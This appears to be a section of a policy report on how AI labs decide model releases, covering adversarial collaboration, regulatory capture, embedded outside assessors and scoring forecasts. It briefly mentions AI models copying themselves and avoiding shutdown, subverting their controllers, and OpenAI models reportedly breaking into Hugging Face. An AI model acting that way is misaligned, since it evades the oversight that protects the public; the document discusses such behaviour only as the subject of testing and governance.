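The researchers believed their method was new until one of its earlier users wrote to them. Their *Erratum* (2001) credits Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke, who had used a similar method in 1988. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2021 and partly confirmed the result (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*). They found the error again for Linda but not for a second character, James, and they found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

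### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration tested two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends mainly on densely connected areas towards the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the front of the brain is central to this process.

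In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects and letters for up to 1.5 seconds. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay active and synchronised for as long as the picture was visible. Supporters of workspace theory predicted a short burst of activity at the front when the picture appeared and another when it disappeared.

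Both sides helped design the experiment and registered their predictions in advance, with criteria for passing and failing. Neutral teams then collected and analysed the data. They recorded brain activity in three ways, so nobody could blame a bad result on one instrument.

The results conflicted with parts of both theories. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the picture did, but the areas there did not stay synchronised. The front of the brain responded when the picture appeared, but generally showed no second burst of activity when it disappeared.

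Kahneman, who advised the project, had warned its leaders that opponents don't change their minds. When they see an inconvenient result, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it. According to Quanta Magazine, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, suggested that the researchers had not sampled enough of the brain to detect the synchrony. Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suspected that the volunteers' minds had wandered before the picture disappeared.

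Boly had a point, because surgeons had implanted only 12 electrodes in the relevant visual areas across some of the volunteers, compared with 472 at the front of the brain. The two sides could have agreed beforehand how many electrodes they needed for a negative result to count. A lab should likewise decide in advance how many attempts a test must include for a clean result to count.

Other scientists then disputed whether the experiment had tested the theories. Hakwan Lau, who has his own theory, reviewed the paper for the journal *Nature* and argued that it had not specified precisely enough where in the brain to test each prediction. The New York Times (2025) reports that Lau and 123 other experts signed an open letter in September 2023 that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues later argued in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*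 (2025) that the theory's core claims are untestable even in principle. The theory's supporters replied that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact".

Ferrante and colleagues had acknowledged part of this problem. They tested claims about where and when brain activity occurs, because the mathematical core of each theory is hard to test directly. A theorist could therefore give up a claim about a brain area and keep the theory. The researchers declined to give a verdict and asked readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

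An agreement between two opponents doesn't bind anyone else. If a lab's decider hasn't accepted the test before the result arrives, they can dismiss the result as easily as Lau did. The decider should therefore sign the agreement too.

The opponents had agreed in advance that some predictions mattered more than others, but they had no formula for combining the results into an overall score for each theory. *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot* describes a later project that tries to fix this by having its members register their predictions and combine the results with a statistical method chosen in advance. But *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, from the same project, warns that opponents looking for a test on which everyone can make a prediction may settle for one that is peripheral to their theories. Two owners at a lab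 could similarly agree on a test because it is easy to run, even though neither thinks it matters much.

### People who disagree about AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute used the method on a dispute closer to those at AI labs. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The question was whether AI would cause human extinction or an irreversible collapse of civilisation by 2100.

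Participants read background material, argued online and held regular video calls in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously.

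The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also came up with about 250 ideas for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find a model able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

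A mathematical rule helps explain why short-term questions did so little. A person's current estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by the chance they give each one. Suppose a worried person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives some reassuring event a 20% chance. If the event would lower their estimate to 6.2%, its absence must raise it to 29.7%. The same rule applies to a sceptic. So if both people give the event the same chance, the expected gap between them stays the same, as long as the worried person would remain the more worried one either way. A question can be expected to bring them closer only if they give its possible answers different probabilities.

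In an earlier tournament run by the institute, superforecasters and AI experts disagreed about extinction but gave similar answers to many short-term questions. Superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025. Both groups predicted this too late, so the result is weak evidence about which group is right about catastrophe.

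Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform people at almost all economically important mental work by 2100. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups gave similar chances of AI causing extinction or some other severe harm over the next thousand years (40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics). Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps.

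*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), the journal version, is subtitled "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration". Those limits may be less severe at a lab, where the owners disagree about one model over the next few months rather than all AI until 2100, and where a test can measure much of what divides them.

### What the method costs and who agrees to it

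In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such collaborations. About 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. No scholar thought the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed enough.

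Most of them still thought the work was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. All but two said they would do it again, nine of them with reservations. Serious conflict was rare, which some scholars credited to a good arbiter.

This sample is probably too favourable, because everyone in it had finished or nearly finished a project and nobody who had abandoned one replied. Isch and colleagues also suspect that scholars with doubts about their own theory are especially reluctant to take part. A lab can require its two owners to take part, but it can't make them curious or fair-minded, so its results could be worse than those of volunteers who chose each other.

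These projects vary widely in how much time and money they take. The consciousness project took seven years from its first meeting to publication, partly because the pandemic closed laboratories, according to ARC-COGITATE's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. For one of the Linda experiments, the researchers paid students $1 each. Most of the extra effort goes into agreeing on the design, which Isch and colleagues found can prevent arguments later.

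### An agreement before a launch test

Suppose two owners disagree about whether skilled attackers could get round a new model's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. The danger owner puts the chance at 3% and the delay owner at 0.5%. As in the earlier worked case, holding a safe model costs $10 million and releasing a dangerous one costs $990 million, so the threshold for holding the model is a 1% chance of danger. The danger owner therefore wants to hold it, and the delay owner wants to release it.

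The two owners agree that an outside team they both accept will attack the safeguards for five days with a paying customer's access. The safeguards count as broken if the team gets the model to carry out a complete attack on a practice network. The team gets the same fee whatever it finds and reports to both owners at the same time. In earlier trials, it broke 16 of 20 systems with known weaknesses and 1 of 20 sound ones, so the owners assume it catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

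Each owner then writes down what the result would do to their estimate.

| | Danger owner | Delay owner |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger before the test | 3% (hold) | 0.5% (release) |
| Chance that the team succeeds | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Chance of danger if the team fails | 0.65% (release) | 0.11% (release) |
| Chance of danger if the team succeeds | 33% (hold) | 7.4% (hold) |

Either result would settle what to do. If the team succeeds, the owners' estimates end up further apart than before, at 33% and 7.4%, but both owners would hold back the model. They can agree on the decision without agreeing on the estimate, as long as the test puts both of them on the same side of the threshold.

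Writing the numbers down can also show that a test is useless before anyone runs it. Because twenty trials are not many, a cautious danger owner might assume that the team catches only 60% of dangerous models. A failed attack would then lower that owner's estimate only to 1.3%, and they would still want to hold the release. The owners could add a second, independent team using different methods. If it had the same 60% and 5% rates and both teams failed, the danger owner's estimate would fall to about 0.55%, and they could accept the release.

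The agreement should also cover the harm from delay. The owners might decide to ask 40 waiting customers whether a rival's model already meets their needs, and to cut the estimated loss from a hold to $2 million if at least 30 say yes. The threshold would then fall to 0.2%. If the outside team failed to break the safeguards, the danger owner's estimate would be 0.65%, so they would still want to hold, while the delay owner's would be 0.11%, so they would want to release. The decider would have to choose, but would know exactly which estimates the two owners disagreed on.

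### What fits into two weeks

A lab with two weeks can keep most of this if it limits itself to one or two questions:

- **Day 1:** Each owner writes half a page making the other's case and revises it until the other accepts it.
- **Days 2 and 3:** The owners choose the test and fill in their estimates. The decider signs the agreement.
- **Days 4 to 8:** The outside team runs the test, and nobody tells either owner how it is going.
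- **Days 9 to 12:** Each owner may ask for one short follow-up.
- **Days 13 and 14:** Each owner writes a page of comments, and the decider chooses.

An owner may have a good reason to depart from the agreed numbers, such as the team losing two days to a broken server. The owner should then explain in the comments what went wrong and why the agreement didn't allow for it. Owners can still make excuses, but a written explanation makes them easy to recognise.

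The trials on 40 earlier systems will take longer than two weeks, so the lab has to run them between launches, when neither owner knows which side the results will help. AI may speed up some of the other work, as it did in a dispute among psychologists that Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. A lab could have a model other than the one awaiting approval suggest tests that both owners might accept.

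## How are approval bodies captured, and what protects them?

An approval body is captured when its decisions steadily favour an interest it was supposed to judge. This rarely involves bribery. A company can choose and remove the reviewers, pay them in shares, control what they learn or hire them later, and reviewers who share the company's outlook may favour it without any pressure. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the companies. That helps with several of these problems, but the companies still control access and can withhold evidence from the public. The assessors also look for danger, and none is responsible for checking whether a release was held back needlessly.

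### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. For example, US regulators limited entry into trucking, which protected existing firms.

In 1991, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole modelled how a firm can capture its regulator by getting it to withhold information. The agency sometimes learns a fact that would cost the firm money if reported, and the firm can offer an official favours to keep quiet. These favours are usually worth less to the official than they cost the firm. The government can prevent the deal by making honest reporting worth more to the official than silence, or by reducing what the firm gains from silence.

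Reviewers face less pressure to hide a failed safety test if the failure can lead to a limited release instead of a complete hold. Suppose a failure means a complete hold, and hiding it is worth $5 million to the lab's product group, which can pass on 2% of that to the reviewer through promotions and bonuses. The reviewer then gains $100,000 by staying silent. If the failure led to a limited release instead, hiding it might be worth only $1 million to the product group and $20,000 to the reviewer.

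Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought that people accuse regulators of capture too easily. They asked for evidence of three things:

- what the public interest required, in enough detail that someone could dispute it
- a shift in policy away from that and towards the industry's interest
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused the shift

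A safety team that approves 95% of releases isn't necessarily captured, since 95% of them may be safe. A stronger sign of capture would be if the team demanded less evidence for the most profitable launches and had started doing so after a product executive complained.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish between strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak capture, where regulation still does some good. A safety review is worth repairing if it is only weakly captured. Strong capture makes it worse than having no review, perhaps because people relax their own checks when they see its approval.

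### Capture that favours delay

Stigler's truckers gained from keeping competitors out, so an industry can benefit from slow approval as well as from fast approval. An established AI company could gain from an outside approval process that takes a year, because a smaller rival would run out of money first. Inside a lab, the team that runs a profitable older model may find reasons to hold back the cheaper model that would replace it.

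Reviewers can also bend decisions to protect themselves from blame. This falls outside Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture because no outsider has to influence the reviewers, but it harms users in the same way. A safety team that grows with every extra test has a similar interest in more testing.

Approval decisions that favour large firms are weak evidence of capture. In the 2004 article *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter modelled a drug regulator that nobody had influenced and that wanted only to learn about products and protect its reputation. Its decisions could still favour established firms. A lab might likewise approve updates from its most experienced team faster because it knows more about that team's work.

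### Boeing's reviewers and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's staff. Boeing employed about 1,500 of these reviewers while developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office overseeing them had just over 40 people. The reviewers acted for the FAA, but Boeing selected them, paid them and decided on their promotions.

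Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor caused a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee's September 2020 report on its investigation included an internal Boeing survey from 2016. Of the reviewers who responded, 39% said they had felt undue pressure and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

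The investigators also found that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the delegated reviewers knew about this, but Boeing didn't tell the FAA. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

An honest regulator can believe a false account, so deception isn't capture. But the committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected, including one about protecting the 737 MAX's rudder cables from engine debris. Those cases fit Carpenter and Moss's standard much better, because the specialists had stated what safety required and the managers then shifted the decision in Boeing's favour.

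Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. Under the new law, the FAA approves the individual reviewers and assigns advisers to them. Boeing's managers face civil penalties if they interfere with a reviewer's work. FAA engineers who oversee a manufacturer have to wait two years after leaving the agency before they can represent that manufacturer to it. This rule previously covered only inspectors.

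The reform is incomplete. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that Boeing had reorganised the reviewers' management and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the rankings that determine who loses work in a downturn. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years, and that September it began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft again, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors.

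An AI lab's internal safety staff are in a weaker position than Boeing's reviewers were even before the reform, because Boeing's reviewers had a formal duty to a public agency that could refuse to certify the aircraft. A safety reviewer at a lab works for the company that profits from the release and usually has no such agency to report to.

### Who appoints and removes the reviewers

OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders may not know who the members are, in which case they can't notice if a persistent objector is removed. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that the 2025 Preparedness Framework did not name the group's members, though a spokesperson identified Sandhini Agarwal as its chair.

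OpenAI had also replaced the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, without announcing it. It moved Aleksander Mądry to other work in July 2024, and Mądry's successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post by April 2025. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety role who was "empowered at all". Candela joined a healthcare team and explained the move as a wish to return to hands-on work. Two quiet changes in a year are a reason to ask questions, but they don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for objecting.

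In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and had divided the team's work among existing teams. According to Constantin, the company described the change as streamlining before a public share sale, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

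Both sides agree that OpenAI assigned biological and cyber risks to separate senior staff. This could improve accountability, because each risk now has one person who answers for it. Constantin argues that no single team sees all the risks any more, which matters if a model's dangers combine. OpenAI replies that Jain sees all of them.

The timing is consistent with capture, but the training pauses and launch delay that followed are less so. A better test would be whether the new arrangement can stop a profitable launch when nobody outside the lab is watching.

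### Shares and later jobs

Staff at AI labs often own shares in their employer, and Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026. A reviewer who owns shares still has a financial reason to avoid a disaster, because it could ruin the company, but shareholders bear only part of the harm.

Suppose the company in the earlier worked case would pay only $300 million of the $990 million loss from a dangerous release, and the public would bear the rest. A needless hold still costs $10 million, so shareholders gain from a release if the chance of danger is below 10 / (10 + 300), or about 3.2%, instead of 1%. A reviewer who thought like a shareholder would therefore approve the model in that case, which has a 3% chance of being dangerous, although the lab should hold it.

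The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that when OpenAI's directors make decisions about safety and security, they may consider only the company's mission, not its shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI agreed to this when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed it to restructure. But the rule covers only directors, and executives and staff usually settle most of a release decision before the board hears about it.

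OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a page by critics. The critics argue that these nine can't easily put the mission ahead of investors' returns.

Outside reviewers who own no shares in a lab may still hope that it will hire them, give them a contract or buy their company. One of OpenAI's four outside assessors is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal suggests Goodfire wasn't seeking a sale, but a company that could receive such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the potential buyer.

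A cooling-off period, during which a reviewer can't take a job with the company they reviewed, reduces this temptation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and the disclosure of conflicts among the company's protocols for its assessors. A long period would keep out some good people, since few specialists can assess the most advanced models and many of them expect to work at a lab eventually. Someone who leaves a lab to become an assessor does less harm, because they know where to look.

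### What reviewers get to know

An approval body can't review a release that nobody submits to it. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such releases. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that, according to the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval first. Microsoft initially denied using GPT-4 in those tests, but then confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

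Even if the board's members were completely independent, that would have made no difference. A rule that relies on the product team to report its own plans is easiest to break when the team is in a hurry, so a lab should put a technical lock on deployment that stops engineers from giving a model to users until the system has a record of the approval.

Employees can also tell reviewers what management leaves out, if they feel safe doing so. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises that staff can report breaches anonymously and without retaliation. Reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer go to at least one board member. Anthropic also promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice if the public version leaves out something important. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns also forbids retaliation and has a separate procedure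 for concerns about AI safety.

### A shared outlook

People who train together, work in the same offices and share friends can come to agree on what counts as a reasonable risk. James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. It is hard to prove because sincere agreement with a company looks the same as biased judgment in its favour.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for many of the leading labs, has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, and argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

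The field is small, so the same people turn up in several roles. Paul Christiano once worked at OpenAI, founded the organisation from which METR grew, and was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. That experience is valuable, but a committee whose members have similar histories could share blind spots.

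Some of these ties push towards delay. Christiano has warned for years about AI catastrophe, and METR describes its mission as providing evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Assessors who entered the field because they feared disaster may overestimate danger. A lab that relies on them needs someone with a different background to question a hold, as well as someone who isn't a friend of the product team to question a launch.

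### Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers

Under Anthropic's written rules for external review of its risk reports, neither the reviewing organisation, nor the reviewers, nor anyone above them in that organisation can have a financial interest in Anthropic. These people also can't have family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic employees. The organisation's revenue and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire it.

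Anthropic's chief executive helps make the final decision but, as a co-founder who owns shares, could not pass the first of these tests. This is defensible if the outsiders are there to correct for it.

Anthropic must consult its board about the choice of reviewers, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve that choice. This keeps the chief executive from picking friendly reviewers alone. The trust can also ask for a review that the company didn't plan. But the trust's independence is limited, because Anthropic set it up in 2023 so that a large enough majority of shareholders could change its powers.

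The rules also require Anthropic to get a full outside review only when a model could automate AI research and the public report omits important evidence, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board getting it and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic can therefore act before they finish, though it says it may later require their review to come first.

An invited reviewer can disagree with a lab. METR (2026) examined the automated research part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and accepted the conclusion, but found that the report did not adequately support it. A reviewer who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left out that criticism.

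### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, labs had much more control over what outside testers published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about its June test of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access like that of employees. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that there are six of these staff and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

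Their first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much control Anthropic still has over what is published. METR stated its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern about research on speeding up AI. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

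OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. OpenAI then published principles for outside assessors, which give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The delay is sensible when a finding would help attackers, but a finding might never be published if the company can keep extending the delay.

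On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on quite different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project to find out whether models try to subvert the people controlling them, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on the quality of OpenAI's own tests.

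| Assessor | Scope | What the company controls | What the assessor can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access like that of employees | Redaction of non-public information | Its conclusions, and whether they depend on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, on subversion by models | Access, approved staff contacts and redaction of confidential evidence | Two reports, including the limits on its work |
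| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on selected alignment tests | Access, approval of Transluce's staff and redaction | Findings on released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | The choice of run and the agreed access | Its assessment, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Access | Lessons from the work, which is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

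According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. At Boeing, reviewers' accounts of pressure were among the most revealing evidence, and a company would have little reason to confirm such accounts.

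Transluce accepts no payment and will give its full findings to the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI had no plans to release the model that broke into Hugging Face, so if a similar problem arose, Transluce could tell the committee but not the public.

Critics say that OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors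 but agrees that OpenAI has not kept the promise.

Gyges' objection to METR's work at Anthropic goes further, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the arrangement to bank regulators who work alongside a bank's staff, but a bank can't remove its regulators. METR's main power is publicity. It takes no money from AI companies, although it uses free computing tokens from them, so it could survive losing access and tell the public why it lost it. That would embarrass Anthropic but wouldn't stop a launch.

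Gyges thinks embedding METR looks like an attempt to evade real oversight, which would make it strong capture. The evidence so far fits weak capture at most, since METR has published criticism and disclosed the limits on its work. The arrangement would do more harm than good if it persuaded lawmakers they no longer needed to act. Illinois lawmakers have already passed a law that, from January 2028, will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

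Even a free and well-informed assessor may have no effect on a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that assessments may have little effect if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. A lab could address this by requiring whoever decides on the release to answer each serious finding in writing before launch.

### Does the delay owner need the same protection?

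The delay owner will often argue for what the company already wants. When they do, nobody is likely to dismiss them for it, and a danger owner needs protection far more.

The delay owner sometimes argues for decisions that would cost the company money. They might push to release a cheap model that would take customers from an expensive one, or to give hospitals early access that brings in little revenue. After a public incident, executives may want a long hold to reassure lawmakers, and the delay owner may be the only person asking whether it still makes anyone safer. If the company can fire them for making these arguments, they will learn to object only to holds that the chief executive also dislikes.

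The delay owner needs the same security against dismissal and the same right to reach the board as the danger owner. Their independence from revenue needs more attention, because a delay owner with launch bonuses or a large shareholding would have the same incentive to launch as the head of product. A lab could pay both owners a fixed salary, give them no new shares while they hold the job, and have the board decide on their pay and removal. It could also require the delay owner to report the public's losses from a hold separately from the company's, since the sales department can tell the decider only about the company's.

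Outside assessors could help here too. None of the announced projects at OpenAI examines whether a safeguard blocks too much harmless use or whether a hold has lasted too long. An assessor with access to the records of a past hold could check what the hold achieved and who went without the model. OpenAI would have reason to welcome a finding that it had been too careful, so this assessor would need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as those for assessors who look for danger.

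## How can each owner be judged after the decision?

A lab learns little about either owner from the outcome of one launch. It can learn more from the reasons each owner gave beforehand, from small predictions it can check within weeks, and from records of near misses and of who lost out because of delays. In a large forecasting tournament, people held accountable for their results made more accurate forecasts than people held accountable for their methods. But the forecasters had more than a hundred questions to learn from, and a lab releases only a few major models a year.

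### Why the outcome is a poor judge

A release can be the right decision and still end badly. In the earlier worked case, a clean test left a 0.65% chance of danger, so about one in 150 releases approved on such a result would go wrong.

A company that refuses a release never sees what the model would have done. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes the same problem for intelligence analysts, whose forecasts about a policy are hard to check if the government never adopts it. A sound warning can also look alarmist because people acted on it. If the danger owner warns that attackers will bypass a safeguard and the lab strengthens it, no attack may succeed. If the danger owner instead gave two forecasts, one for the release as planned and one for the release with the stronger safeguard, the lab could check at least the second.

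Labs have one advantage over banks, which seldom learn whether a borrower they refused would have repaid. A lab eventually releases most of the models it delays, as OpenAI did with Astra, so it can see how they fare. If attackers then work on the model for months without success, the delay may have prevented little. But the model may be safe only because the lab used the delay to improve its safeguards.

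Keeping a copy of the old safeguards would help separate these explanations. Suppose the lab collects 1,000 real attacks after the release and runs them against both versions. If the new safeguards block 999 and the old ones block 998, the work done during the hold made little difference. If the old ones block only 900, the work made a large difference. The test somewhat overstates how well the old safeguards would have worked, because attackers would have adapted to them if they had stayed in use.

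### Answering for methods or for results

A lab could judge each owner on how they reasoned (process accountability) or on what happened (outcome accountability), and either can backfire. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when having to justify a judgment reduces bias, has no effect or increases bias.

People tend to examine the evidence carefully and look for holes in their own case if they know from the start that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose opinion they don't know. Once they have committed themselves, they put most of their effort into defending what they did. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that defending past decisions makes people more extreme and more rigid. He also described people who move towards their audience's view and return to their own when the audience has gone.

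A lab should therefore tell both owners, before they see any test results, how it will judge them. It also shouldn't choose a judge whose preferred decision they can guess, such as a chief executive who wants to launch.

A danger owner who answers mainly to safety researchers and a delay owner who answers mainly to the sales department may also be tempted to stress information that their own side will accept, instead of the most accurate information. Accountability sometimes had this effect in *Do the Right Thing*, which put account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies into a simulated meeting about an advertisement. The two owners would have less reason to do this if both answered to the same board.

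Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for judging people by results and the case for judging them by method. Judging by results can punish people for bad luck, and frightened forecasters may all say the same thing because they can't all be fired. Judging by method can become a ritual in which people spend their effort on looking rigorous. At a lab, that ritual would also take time, so a danger owner with flawless paperwork might be causing needless delay.

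A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency compared the two in 2014 and 2015. Over ten months it asked 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June. Researchers randomly assigned forecasters to three groups:

- The first answered only for accuracy.
- The second answered only for method. Half of their score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half from how useful other forecasters found their explanations.
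- The third answered equally for accuracy and method.

The accuracy group's combined forecasts scored 0.28, the mixed group's 0.30 and the method group's 0.33, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The accuracy group's lead over the method group grew during the tournament, although individual forecasters in the two groups differed less than the combined forecasts did. The method group wrote the most persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts after reading 10.6% of them, compared with 9.9% of the mixed group's and 8.2% of the accuracy group's.

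The mixed group got most of both benefits, which suits an owner who has to be right and also convince a decider. But forecasters in the tournament learned the right answer about three times a month. A flagship launch is also politically charged, and chance plays a large part in it. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made it worse.

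A lab could judge the owners' advice on a major launch by the reasoning behind it. It could judge their small, frequent predictions, such as how soon outsiders will break a safeguard, by how accurate they turn out to be. The lab would learn more about the owners' judgment from forty such predictions a year than from three launches.

### How one event can reverse a ranking

The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score. In its simplest form, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A 30% forecast scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 if the event occurs and 0.3² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The tournament added up the squared differences for every possible answer, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Forecasters can expect their best score by stating the probability they believe, so they gain nothing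 by exaggerating.

With few events, though, the score is unreliable. Suppose the danger owner gives every launch a 30% chance of an incident and the delay owner gives every launch 5%. Their average scores over ten launches would be as follows.

| Incidents in ten launches | Danger owner | Delay owner | Who looks more accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.090 | 0.003 | Delay owner |
| 1 | 0.130 | 0.093 | Delay owner |
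| 2 | 0.170 | 0.183 | Danger owner |
| 3 | 0.210 | 0.273 | Danger owner |

The second incident alone reverses the ranking. Even if 30% were the right forecast, there would be a 15% chance of at most one incident in ten launches, and the delay owner would then look more accurate.

When one event matters this much, both owners have a reason to argue about what counts. Tetlock and Mellers warn that people can inflate their scores by reclassifying errors as "almost right" or by adding easy questions. A delay owner could hide one bad forecast among 90 forecasts that trivial updates will go well. The lab can prevent this by giving both owners the same list of questions and defining what counts as an incident before the launch.

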